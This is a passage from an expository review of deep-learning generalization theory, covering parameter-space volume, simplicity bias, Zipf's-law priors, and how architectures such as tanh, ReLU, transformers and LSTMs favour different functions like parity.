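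Each copied weight can vary within a short interval around its value in the small network. This works only if a slight change in all the small network's weights changes its output only slightly. If the output depends on exact weight values, the intervals must be very short and the copies have little volume. The spare units have strongly negative biases, and the weights from the copied units to the spare units stay close to zero. This keeps the spare units off, so their outgoing weights are free to vary.

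Let w and d be the width and depth of the small network (its units per layer and its number of layers), W and D the width and depth of the large one, and n the number of training examples. A layer of the large network has about W² weights. Of these, w² are copies and w(W − w) lead from copied units to spare ones, so wW have to lie in short intervals. Over D layers that makes about wWD constrained weights. Each divides the volume by a factor whose logarithm can grow in proportion to d, because a perturbation may grow exponentially as it passes through the small network. This gives the rate

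error ≲ wdWD / n

up to logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. "Error" means the probability that the output on a new input misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10. The large network has about 9 million weights, and wdWD is 300,000. With 3 million examples, the rate is 0.1. Doubling the large network's width raises the rate to 0.2, and bringing it back to 0.1 takes another 3 million examples. The omitted factors are large, so these numbers illustrate how the bound scales and are not realistic sample sizes.

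Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt m of the n labels, and still require the random network to fit all n. No small network that computes f can do this, so the proof adds a component that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example and leaves the output unchanged almost everywhere else. As before, the proof only needs this component to exist. The rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n. In the example, 100 corrupted labels raise it from 0.1 to 0.2. If 1% of the labels are wrong, it rises to about 30, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore covers less label noise in wider networks.

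### Where extra width hurts

These upper bounds on the error rise as the large network gets wider, but the error itself may not. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check does get worse with width in one setting.

The setting is matrix factorization, a common simplified model in neural network theory. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. In a rank-one table, for example, all the rows are multiples of a single row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. The learner represents the table as a product of matrices, which act as the layers of a network, with or without an activation function between them.

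Each entry in the product is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. By the central limit theorem, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables as the width grows. In the limit, learning that three of them are 1, 2 and 3 doesn't change the distribution of the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for activations with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or the identity, guess and check in this limit is no more likely to generalize than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between their probabilities of generalizing shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

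By contrast, an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, which the group restates, shows that gradient descent starting from very small random weights recovers the table with high probability at any network width. The theorem applies to two-layer networks with no activation function, given sufficiently informative measurements. In the group's experiments on 5-by-5 tables of rank one, with 15 measurements, guess and check fell to chance level as width increased, while gradient descent kept generalizing well.

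Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so it is close to rank one even before it is fitted to data. For linear networks and a rank-one target, with the product rescaled to a fixed size, the group proved that the probability that guess and check fails to generalize falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

The width theorem assumes a fixed training tolerance, which is how closely a draw must match the measurements. It does not show whether guess and check would work with a strict enough tolerance chosen separately for each width.

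### Neural heat death

Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, found a case in which volume overwhelms the training data altogether. They studied Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every moment. The strength of the noise is the temperature, T. With a penalty λ on large weights, the process settles into a distribution in which the probability density of a weight setting θ is proportional to

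exp(−[L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²/2] / T)

where L is the training loss and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The group then let λ shrink toward zero at a fixed temperature, so that the weights could spread over an ever larger region.

A ReLU network with at least two hidden layers and no bias terms outputs zero for every input if all the weights into its second hidden layer are negative, because that layer receives only non-negative numbers and so all its units output zero. Such dead networks occupy a fixed share of the directions in weight space, and multiplying their weights by any positive number leaves them dead. In a live network with D layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. Far from the origin, its outputs and loss are therefore enormous, and the exponential makes its probability negligible. In what the group calls neural heat death, the probability of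 the zero function approaches 1 as λ approaches zero, however badly that function fits the data, because almost all of the available space then lies far from the origin.

They also simulated a network with three hidden layers and no penalty, trained on two examples. Over time, more of its neurons went dead, the probability that it output zero climbed toward 1, and the training loss rose.

The proof requires that scaling up any nonzero function makes the loss grow without limit. Squared error on the whole input distribution meets this requirement. The usual classification loss does not if the network classifies every example correctly, because larger outputs then reduce the loss. SGD noise also differs from Langevin noise because it is stronger in some directions than in others. Finally, the theorem concerns a vanishing penalty. The group proved that long training without a penalty leads to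 the same limit, but only for a much simpler model where each input has its own chain of weights, so the evidence for ReLU networks is the simulation.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Heat death is possible because the noisy process does not have to fit the training data, whereas guess and check rejects the zero function if any training example requires a nonzero output. Portilheiro and colleagues get a different result when they lower the temperature to zero before removing the penalty: the distribution then concentrates on the networks that fit best and, among those, on the ones with the smallest weights. Heat death therefore does not contradict the volume hypothesis, which compares only networks that fit, but it is a reason not to treat all of an unbounded weight space as available volume.

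The results on width disagree mostly because they hold different things fixed. Buzaglo and colleagues and Madhow and Wang ask how much data a network of a given width needs, while Alexander and colleagues fix the set of measurements and let the width grow. A network with one hidden unit can produce a rank-one table, so redundancy favors such a table in their setting too, but each spare unit has to be switched off, which reduces its volume. In the example with 100 inputs, going from 1,000 to 2,000 hidden units raises the number of training examples needed from 42,000 to about 69,000. A 5-by-5 table has only 25 numbers to measure, so the amount of data cannot keep increasing with the width.

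Valle Pérez and colleagues, however, used an infinite-width approximation for their image classifiers and still found that the correct labels had far more than an equal share of the volume. The difference from matrix factorization is probably in how much one output reveals about another. A wide ReLU classifier tends to give similar images the same label, so each training label carries information about the labels of similar images. In matrix factorization, the rows of the table are separate outputs of the network, and in a very wide network separate outputs become independent, which removes the link between rows needed to fill in the missing entries.

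## A network whose simplicity bias can be weakened

If simplicity bias makes networks generalize, a network with less of it should generalize worse. The experiments on ReLU networks could not test this, because changing the spread of a ReLU network's initial weights barely changes P(f). So some other property of those networks might have produced the good results. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh units, whose bias they could weaken by starting from larger random weights.

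### From order to chaos

The group drew each weight from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the width of the layer, and varied σ from 1 to 8. For a layer of 40 units, this gives standard deviations from 0.16 to 1.26. When the weights are small, the signals from two different inputs become more alike from layer to layer (the ordered regime). Large weights push the tanh units toward their limits of −1 and 1, and small differences between inputs grow with each layer (the chaotic regime). For very deep networks without bias terms, the boundary between the two regimes is at σ = 1.

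The simplicity bias disappears at the chaotic extreme. Mingard, Rees and colleagues show in their supplementary material that as width, depth and σ all go to infinity, a random network's outputs on different inputs become independent. In this limit, either output is equally likely for each of the 128 possible inputs, so every function has probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

The bias of a ten-layer network changes more gradually. It starts to weaken noticeably at a σ of about 1.5, and some of it remains at σ = 8. Reducing σ below 1 does not strengthen the bias. When the weights are very small, the tanh units are almost linear, so the network behaves much like a single threshold unit, which has a slightly weaker bias than a deep network.

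### Training with a strong and a weak bias

The task is again to learn a yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs. The network has ten layers of 40 tanh units and can express all 2¹²⁸ functions at any σ, so differences in results cannot come from what the network can represent.

For each target function, the group trained the network from 1,000 random starts, using the same variant of SGD as Valle Pérez and colleagues. Each run trained the network on 64 randomly chosen inputs until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64. For comparison, the group considered an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set and therefore gets half of the test inputs wrong on average.

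With σ = 1, the error rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity, as it had for ReLU networks. With σ = 8, the error on simple targets was much higher than with σ = 1. Both versions did badly on very complex targets. With σ = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while with σ = 8 the learned functions were usually more complex than the target.

Every learner gets exactly half of the unseen inputs wrong on average across all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, so a network that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. By an ideal measure of complexity, about half of all functions have the maximum complexity, so a tiny loss on each of them can offset large gains on the few simple ones.

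### Probability per function and number of functions

The network with σ = 8 still has a strong simplicity bias by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the mean probability of a function. This is not enough, and the reason depends on the number of functions as well as their relative probabilities.

About 2^K functions have complexity K, because each extra binary digit of description doubles the number of functions. The probability P(K) that a random network computes a function of complexity K is therefore about 2^K times the average probability P(f) of each such function. P(K) stays constant as K increases if P(f) falls as 2^(−K), and grows if P(f) falls more slowly.

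Suppose P(f) falls as 2^(−0.8K), and compare functions of eight inputs at K = 40 and K = 140. Eight inputs give 256 outputs, and complexities as high as 140 require more than 128. The table shows how the two levels compare under three priors.

| P(f) proportional to | Probability of one function | Number of functions | Total probability P(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | falls by 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | grows by 2¹⁰⁰ | stays the same |
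| 2^(−0.8K) | falls by 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴ | grows by 2¹⁰⁰ | grows by 2²⁰, about a million |
| 1 (uniform) | stays the same | grows by 2¹⁰⁰ | grows by 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |

In the middle row, any given simple function is 10²⁴ times as likely as any given complex one, yet a random draw is a million times as likely to have the higher complexity. The network with σ = 8 is similar. In 10⁸ random draws with σ = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, while with σ = 8 almost all draws produced complex functions.

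The figure of 10²⁵ is an extrapolation. The mean probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the figure implies a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each of the simplest functions, far too low for them to show up in 10⁸ draws. The group extended the measured trend in P(K) down to the lowest complexities to get the estimate. They checked the method on functions of five inputs, of which there are only about 4.3 billion. In that check, with σ = 8, the constant functions turned up and P(K) grew exponentially. Under Zipf's law, the most common function would have about 4 × 10³⁶ times the mean probability, and the network with σ = 1 follows that law closely.

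Because P(K) is flat at σ = 1, random networks are spread fairly evenly over the range of complexities, and many of them are not simple. But there are so many complex functions that each has a minute probability, and a random complex function has only a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of agreeing with 64 training labels. Conditioning on the training data therefore removes nearly all of the probability at high complexity, while a simple target that fits the data keeps all of its probability.

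### Discarding the complex functions

If the weakened network fails because it has too many complex functions to choose from, removing them should help. The group tested this by discarding every learned function above a complexity limit. They used 100 training inputs, which leaves 2²⁸ functions that fit them, few enough to list for the unbiased learner. For the networks, they trained 5,000 copies and kept those whose functions were under the limit.

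When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. The error was lowest when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, but the error of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed, because that network seldom produced the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples, the functions that fit the training data all had a complexity of about 70 or more for σ = 8, and about 70 or less for σ = 1.

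Limiting complexity also gives the classical guarantee for restricted classes of functions. With at most 2^K functions to choose from and m training examples, a function that fits the examples has error at most about (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 examples, each extra binary digit of allowed complexity adds about 0.7 percentage points to this bound, which accounts for the straight line. The guarantee depends on the class only through its size, so, as Mingard and colleagues point out, a small class of very complicated functions would get the same guarantee, provided one of them fit the data. Limiting complexity is a natural way to get a small class, but it helps only if the class contains the target.

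### Does a larger spread change anything else?

Raising σ also changes where training starts and how it proceeds, and either change could affect generalization independently of P(f). ReLU networks are a useful control because their P(f) hardly depends on σ. They still generalized well at large σ when the group trained them with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss and the one used in the main experiment, which supports the explanation based on the prior. With squared error, however, they generalized worse as σ rose, although their prior hardly changed. The group attributes this to squared error's fixed targets of −1 and 1, which make the scale of the initial outputs matter more.

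*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* reports a larger effect in ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR10. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% to 58.6% as the initial spread rose from 0.1 to 2.5, although the networks fit more than 99.5% of the training examples throughout. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 did not help. ResNet-9 uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size and so largely cancels the scale of the weights before it. The drop in accuracy is therefore probably due more to the course of training than to a different P(f).

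The gap also depended on the training method. It shrank to 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and disappeared with a standard SGD recipe that used a higher learning rate, momentum, augmented data and weight decay. Mingard suggests that weight decay may contribute by shrinking the weights, which can move a network that started in the chaotic regime back toward the ordered one. The initial P(f) then no longer describes the region where training ends.

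The 2025 experiment also tested the prior more directly by using it to predict the complexity of the functions training would find. For each level of complexity, the group took the five functions closest to the target and averaged their chances of fitting m random training examples, which is (1 − ε)^m for a function with error ε. They then multiplied this average by the prior, P(K). The average depends only on the target and the amount of data, so any difference between the predictions for σ = 1 and σ = 8 comes from the prior.

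The predictions matched the main trends for targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. By this measure, the two networks' distributions differed from each other by 2.26 on average, but from their own predictions by only 0.27 and 0.28. One referee had asked for a statistical test to show that the predicted and observed distributions did not differ significantly, but the tests that the group added showed that the means differed significantly in all but two cases.

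### Photographs, and an objection about size

The group trained fully connected tanh networks with two, five or ten layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR10 images until the networks fit every training label. Test error rose with σ and with depth, both of which move a network further into the chaotic regime. In 20,000 random draws of the ten-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, raising σ from 1 to 2 made labelings with a high critical sample ratio much more common. When the group randomized 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of σ = 1 shrank, as it had for complex seven-input targets. These systems are too large for the group to repeat the prediction from the prior, so the argument relies on their resemblance to the small network.

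One referee of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* thought this was not enough. In the published reviews, the referee calls the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic, and nobody uses such structure empirically", and suggests that the title claim only that ten-layer networks of width 40 show such a bias on seven Boolean variables.

The group replied that they had chosen a small network deliberately. They compared it to the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnetism even though real magnets are far more complicated than its grid of interacting up-or-down spins. They wanted to know why overparameterized networks generalize at all, and that question already arises in the small network, which can overfit and has 2⁶⁴ ways to fit half of the inputs. They also cited calculations for infinitely wide networks that gave similar results.

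After a second round of criticism, they added an experiment with 128 binary inputs, ten layers of 256 units and up to 16,384 training examples. Networks with σ = 1 or 2 learned to copy the first input, and some networks with larger σ began to do so when given enough data. No network learned a random function. The referee had not changed position after the first reply, but two other referees recommended publication.

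The larger experiment answers part of the objection by showing that the pattern of errors is not peculiar to seven inputs. It cannot show that P(K) is flat, because 128 inputs allow 2^(2¹²⁸) functions, too many to sample well enough to measure it. The evidence that the two exponentials cancel therefore still comes mainly from small systems.

Another referee asked what the work added to the theory of infinitely wide networks, which researchers can already use to calculate the error on a given task. The group answered that such calculations show how well a network's bias matches a target but don't explain why it should match. They argued that explaining this also requires looking at the functions the network could have learned but did not.

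### How widely Zipf's law holds

As complexity increases, the fall in each function's probability cancels the growth in the number of functions, which leads to Zipf's law. If a function of complexity K has probability 2^(−K), about 2^K functions are at least as likely, so its rank is roughly 2^K and its probability is roughly one over its rank. A chapter of Mingard's October 2025 thesis examines how general this pattern is.

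The chapter covers fully connected and convolutional networks, a ResNet, a transformer, a network for graph data and a kernel method (a simpler learner that compares inputs by similarity). For each, Mingard took a set of 20 or 100 inputs, allowed two labels, and drew 10⁸ samples. With 20 inputs there are about a million labelings, so the sample can include all of them and the result needs no extrapolation. Apart from the first few ranks, the probabilities followed Zipf's law until close to the rarest functions, where they fell faster.

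With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ labelings, and the sample reaches only a tiny fraction of them. As with the seven-input functions, the evidence is the height of the curve, which matched a law that extends over all ranks. If probability were instead inversely proportional to rank to the power 1.1, the curve would be seven times as high. The curve had the same shape for each architecture, but the order of the functions differed.

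Mingard traces Zipf's law to correlations between a random network's outputs. In a simple case, each output is the sum of a random number shared by all the outputs and another of its own. Both numbers are normally distributed with the same variance, and the label is 1 if their sum is positive. If the shared number is far from zero, nearly all the labels are the same. Every possible number of 1s is equally likely, as for the single threshold unit. Labelings with the same number of 1s split that probability equally, so the curve of probability against rank descends in steps, which roughly follow Zipf's law.

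This prior would be poor for classifying photographs, because it depends only on the number of 1s, not on which images look alike. Zipf's law is therefore not enough for good learning, since the functions ranked near the top also have to resemble the target.

### Flatter and steeper priors

Mingard argues that the law is still necessary. If P(f) is proportional to 1/rank^α, it is also roughly proportional to 2^(−αK), because rank is about 2^K. The middle row of the table has α = 0.8. Mingard proved that if α is below 1 and the learner is trained on a fixed fraction of the inputs, its error on the rest stays above a positive floor however many inputs there are. This holds even for an ideal ranking, with the target first and the others in order of similarity to it. If the learner is trained on half of the inputs and fits them exactly, Mingard's equation gives a floor of 29% for α = 0.5, 5.3%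 for α = 0.8 and 0.2% for α = 0.9. The floor is zero at α = 1.

Counting functions of seven binary variables shows where these errors come from. Suppose the learner has seen 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Then 64 functions fit the training data and make exactly one mistake elsewhere. Describing each one takes seven more binary digits than describing the target, to identify which of the 128 inputs is the exception. With α = 1, each has 1/128 of the target's probability, so together they are half as likely as the target. With α = 0.8, each has 1/2^5.6, or about 1/49, of the target's probability, and together they are 1.3 times as likely as the target. At the same α, the 41,664 functions with three mistakes are together 1.6 times as likely as the target. The target is still the most likely single function, but a draw from the posterior will usually contain a few mistakes.

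Mingard found such flat priors in ten-layer tanh networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. As σ rose, the exponent α fell toward zero and the test error grew. Single threshold units on some sets of Boolean inputs also had flatter priors, because their outputs on different inputs were too weakly correlated.

The argument against priors steeper than Zipf's law concerns learners that tolerate errors in the training labels. If the assumed error rate is 1%, the learner's predictions should differ from about 1% of the labels. With a steep prior, they may differ from far more, because the functions that fit better have too little prior probability. If the functions are ranked in random order, Mingard's formula gives a training error of about 9% for α = 2. For any ranking, a steep prior underfits exponentially many targets in this way, provided the assumed error rate is low enough.

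In *Bounds on learning with power-law priors*, a conference abstract on the same work, Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues conclude that only this type of prior allows successful learning in overparameterized models. This conclusion is too strong for networks that fit every training label. The floor for α = 0.9 is so low that a slightly flatter prior might do little harm in practice, and a network that must fit every label cannot underfit them. A steep prior can still make complex targets harder to learn, but the proof about training error does not show this for such networks.

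Mingard proved that Zipf's law arises in certain kernel methods, but the evidence for networks of ordinary width comes from sampling. None of the networks in the thesis had an initial prior steeper than Zipf's law, but training can have an effect similar to that of a steeper prior. Mingard worked out which prior would reproduce the results of SGD under Bayes' rule. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this effective prior followed Zipf's law at a very low learning rate but could become steeper at high learning rates.

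## What counts as simple depends on the architecture

Two architectures can both follow Zipf's law and still rank functions in different orders, so a function that is simple for one network may be complex for another. Some networks may not favor simple functions at all.

### Random networks as pictures

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks of different architectures in *Neural Redshift*. Most of the networks map two real inputs to one real output, so each function can be drawn as a grayscale image. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a 64-by-64 grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting image in three ways. The first measure breaks the image into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by amplitude. For example, if waves of frequency 1 make up three quarters of the total amplitude and waves of frequency 9 the rest, the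 complexity is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The second does the same with polynomials, averaging their orders instead of frequencies, and the third is Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures correlated closely.

Random ReLU networks almost always computed smooth, low-frequency functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size, as in the chaotic tanh networks. Larger weights give a sine unit a higher frequency, because sin(10x) has ten times as many waves as sin(x). Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by ten only multiplies its output by ten, which scales the function without adding finer detail.

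Other parts of the architecture also matter:

| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | none |
| More layers or larger weights | higher, but hardly at all with ReLU units |
| Layer normalization (rescales the signals in each layer to mean 0 and variance 1) | removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | close to the lowest level for every activation, at any depth |
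| Gating (multiplies signals by one another) | higher with more layers or larger weights, even with ReLU units |

The group also built a network with no bias toward low frequencies. It has one layer of sine units, each fixed at a different frequency, and with random weights it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the group found it practically useless because it has no bias toward any level of complexity. Gradient descent alone is therefore not enough for good generalization.

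### A preferred level of complexity

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has a characteristic level of complexity, which need not be low, and that nearly all random networks with that architecture are close to this level. Training may shift the level by an unknown amount, but an architecture that starts with a higher level should also end with a higher one. The group proposes that a network generalizes best when its level after training matches the target's.

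They tested this on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, where the label depends on the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three versions, but they generalized only when the divisor was 10. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, they multiplied the input to every unit by a constant, which has much the same effect as larger weights. Some of these networks learned all three versions, and the harder versions needed a larger constant.

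In another experiment, each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of color, and either one was enough to predict the label. Networks with a small constant relied on the color, which has the simpler relation to the label. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant.

This evidence does not fully support the proposal. Some activation functions failed on the remainder task whatever the constant, so matching the target's complexity is not enough. Random networks also don't always cluster around one level of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that tanh networks with σ = 1 on seven binary inputs were spread fairly evenly over the range of complexities. The results may differ because they measured the complexity of lists of 128 yes-or-no answers, while the other group measured that of smooth surfaces over two inputs.

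The group also tested transformers, the architecture behind most language models, by generating text from GPT-2 with random weights. They gave it one random token (a word or piece of a word), had it add the most likely next token 100 times, and averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences. The standard model produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Larger scaling factors in the normalization layers also raised complexity. These effects resemble those in the small networks, although a sequence generated from a single token shows only a little of the function that a transformer computes.

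### Activation functions learned for a task

If ReLU's bias suits some tasks and not others, a network should improve when its activation function is free to adapt. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the activation function from straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the points to reduce the error on examples the inner loop did not use. Each round starts from different weights and a different split of the data, so the learned activation function also works in new training runs.

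On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GELU, a widely used smooth variant. The group suggests that researchers found functions such as ReLU and GELU by trial and error, largely on image tasks.

The gains were larger on other tasks. When the network had to predict the class of an image as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, learned activations were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as credit records, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, whose output can change abruptly at a threshold. Learned activations closed this gap, and using a separate learned function for each input sometimes let the network outperform the trees. The best level of complexity varied between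 datasets and was low for some.

The clearest numbers come from arithmetic and similar tasks, where networks often fit the training data long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. For addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation converged about ten times as fast as a ReLU network. The learned activation resembled a sine wave, which suits modular addition because the answers repeat. Across 22 such tasks, each activation's score was its accuracy or speed as a fraction of the best result on that task. ReLU averaged 19.9%, and a single function learned on all 22 tasks averaged 61.5%.

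This comparison favors the learned function, because the group tuned it, but not ReLU, on the same tasks. But functions learned on one task averaged 54.0% across all 22, so most of the gain does not depend on fitting each task separately. Some networks with learned activations later began to overfit, while ReLU networks that had generalized stayed accurate.

On one of the tabular datasets, the group examined the link to volume more directly by changing the weights of trained networks in random directions. Changing the most accurate network this way produced much more complex functions than the one it had learned. Complex functions therefore seem abundant in that part of its weight space, although the test covers only the regions around a few solutions.

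These comparisons measure complexity by how far the output moves up and down along the path from one training example to another. Doubling the output doubles this measure, so a steep straight line can score higher than a gentle wave. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that such measures cannot reliably distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. The wave-based measure in *Neural Redshift* avoids this problem because it divides by the total size of the waves.

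Chang and colleagues instead compared a network's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in images. In one version of CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, making the activation function smoother raised the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. The best strength of the bias again depended on the task. A stronger bias helped with images unlike the training data, and a weaker one helped against tiny changes designed to fool the network.

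### Copying and palindromes

So far, "simple" has mostly meant smooth or slow to change. But a short program can compute a function that is neither, and even a smooth function with a short program can occupy little volume in parameter space.

A very short program can copy 20 binary inputs to 20 binary outputs in order, while copying them in a typical scrambled order takes about 61 more bits to specify. Yet a fully connected network with random weights is exactly as likely to copy the inputs in order as in any other fixed order, because every unit receives signals from the whole layer below and relabeling the output units does not change the distribution of the weights. There are 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so each occupies at most one part in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of the parameter volume.

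Copying looks simple to us because we number the inputs and outputs in the same order, but a fully connected network does not represent that order. If it is trained to copy 20-digit binary numbers and every example is odd, the last digit is always 1. A network that copies the first 19 digits and always ends with 1 fits the training data perfectly, but turns every even number into the next odd one. Learning to copy the first 19 digits does not help it copy the last. A convolutional network uses the same filter at every position, so it needs to learn the copying rule only once.

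Recognizing palindromes raises the same problem. A short program can do it by comparing the first digit with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. But there are about 650 million ways to divide 20 inputs into pairs, each defining a function that checks whether the paired digits match, and a fully connected network gives all these functions the same volume. Training data helps little, since only one random string in 1,024 is a palindrome and a network that always outputs "no" is right 99.9% of the time.

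### Why parity needs a long formula

Parity does not depend on the order of the inputs, so its small volume must have another cause. A program can compute it by keeping one digit in memory and flipping that digit whenever it reads a 1. A program can also easily generate the list of outputs by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy with every digit flipped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems* (2016) notes that this is the Thue-Morse sequence.

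A disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and" terms, has no memory in which to track parity. Each term lists some inputs and the values they must have. Changing any one input changes the parity, so a term that left out an input would give the same answer for two cases with opposite parity. Every term must therefore list all n inputs, which means it covers only one of the 2ⁿ cases. Parity is 1 in half of them, so the formula needs 2^(n−1) terms, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

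*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete network in which each hidden unit is one such term. Each incoming weight is 1 if its input must be 1, −1 if it must be 0, and 0 if it does not matter. With four inputs and eight hidden units, parity needs eight different terms and exact values for all 32 of these weights. The eight terms can be in any order, so the probability that random weights produce parity is 8!/3³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If all 65,536 functions of four inputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In 10⁸ random draws, Mingard and colleagues found all but 631 of the functions, and parity was one of those missing.

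More data can make such a learner worse. For four inputs, the outputs of parity are

0110 1001 1001 0110

A learner that prefers the shortest formula and has seen the first four of the sixteen outputs of four-input parity will repeat 0110, which gets four of the other twelve right. After eight outputs, it will repeat 01101001 and get all eight remaining outputs wrong. A learner that favored the short program that appends a copy with every bit flipped would get them all right. In the seven-input version of the network, a training method that samples roughly in proportion to volume eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven.

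The two kinds of description also disagree on functions other than parity. If a function's truth table repeats 0100, its formula has one term, because the output depends only on the last two inputs. A truth table that repeats 01001 takes about as short a program to produce. But no power of two is a multiple of five, so the output depends on all the inputs, and the formula grows with their number.

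Ordinary networks can compute parity without a separate unit for each term in the formula. With n threshold units, a network can test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at least 2, and so on, and then add the results with alternating signs. The length of the formula therefore overstates how complex parity is for these networks. Parity is still complex for them, because each unit has to give nearly equal weight to every input, and De Palma and colleagues' result for wide ReLU networks shows that parity's volume is exponentially small in those networks too.

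Parity can become easy with a different kind of unit. If we write the digits as 1 and −1, parity is the product of the inputs. *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* reports that compact networks built from products learned parity on up to 100,000 inputs, given training examples in which few inputs were active.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

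Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers and LSTMs have opposite strengths on parity. A transformer can combine information from all positions of a string at once, while an LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one position at a time and updates a memory. The researchers trained both on 30,000 strings of 40 binary digits. When the label was the parity of all 40 digits, LSTMs easily generalized and transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of just four of the digits, transformers generalized, while LSTMs fit every training example but stayed near chance on new ones. Transformers still learned this four-digit parity perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

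Full parity suits a recurrent network because two memory states are enough. For the four-digit version, the network must also track its position in the string, so it needs more states. A transformer can look up the four relevant positions directly.

The group also measured sensitivity, the chance that flipping a random digit changes the output. With large random weights, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute low-sensitivity functions. With the smaller initial weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity and the difference was slight. The group does not treat this bias as a direct explanation of the training results. On strings of varying length, the two architectures performed about equally well, and on real sentiment data, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

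Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, later explained part of the pattern by proving that a transformer that computes parity on long inputs must be brittle. If its outputs are 1 and −1, then on long enough strings even a tiny random change to its weights shifts the output by about as much as replacing every answer with 0. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes such transformers as occupying only a small volume of parameter space. Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not imply brittleness for a function that depends on only a few positions, which is consistent with the success with four-digit parity.

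A bias toward low-sensitivity functions can also hinder learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied training data with errors in the inputs instead of the labels. LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean functions from such data, and transformers learned some but not others. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their low-sensitivity bias, and argues that a model that favored high sensitivity might be able to learn the functions they could not.

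The mismatch remains even when the programming language is close to the architecture. Hahn and Rofin show that parity has a simple program that works for inputs of any length in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The corresponding weights are still brittle. The brittleness disappears if the transformer can output intermediate results, since each step then depends only on the previous result and the next digit.

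A claim that parameter-space volume favors simple functions is incomplete unless it specifies the architecture. The choice of architecture matters most for procedures that repeat a step. A program contains the step once, however often it runs, whereas an ordinary layered network has separate weights in every layer. If a step takes 1,000 weights and has to run 50 times in a row, a layered network needs suitable values for 50,000 weights, while a recurrent network can reuse the same 1,000. A search routine that fits on a page of code may therefore need far more constrained weights in a layered network than in a recurrent one.

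## Whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume

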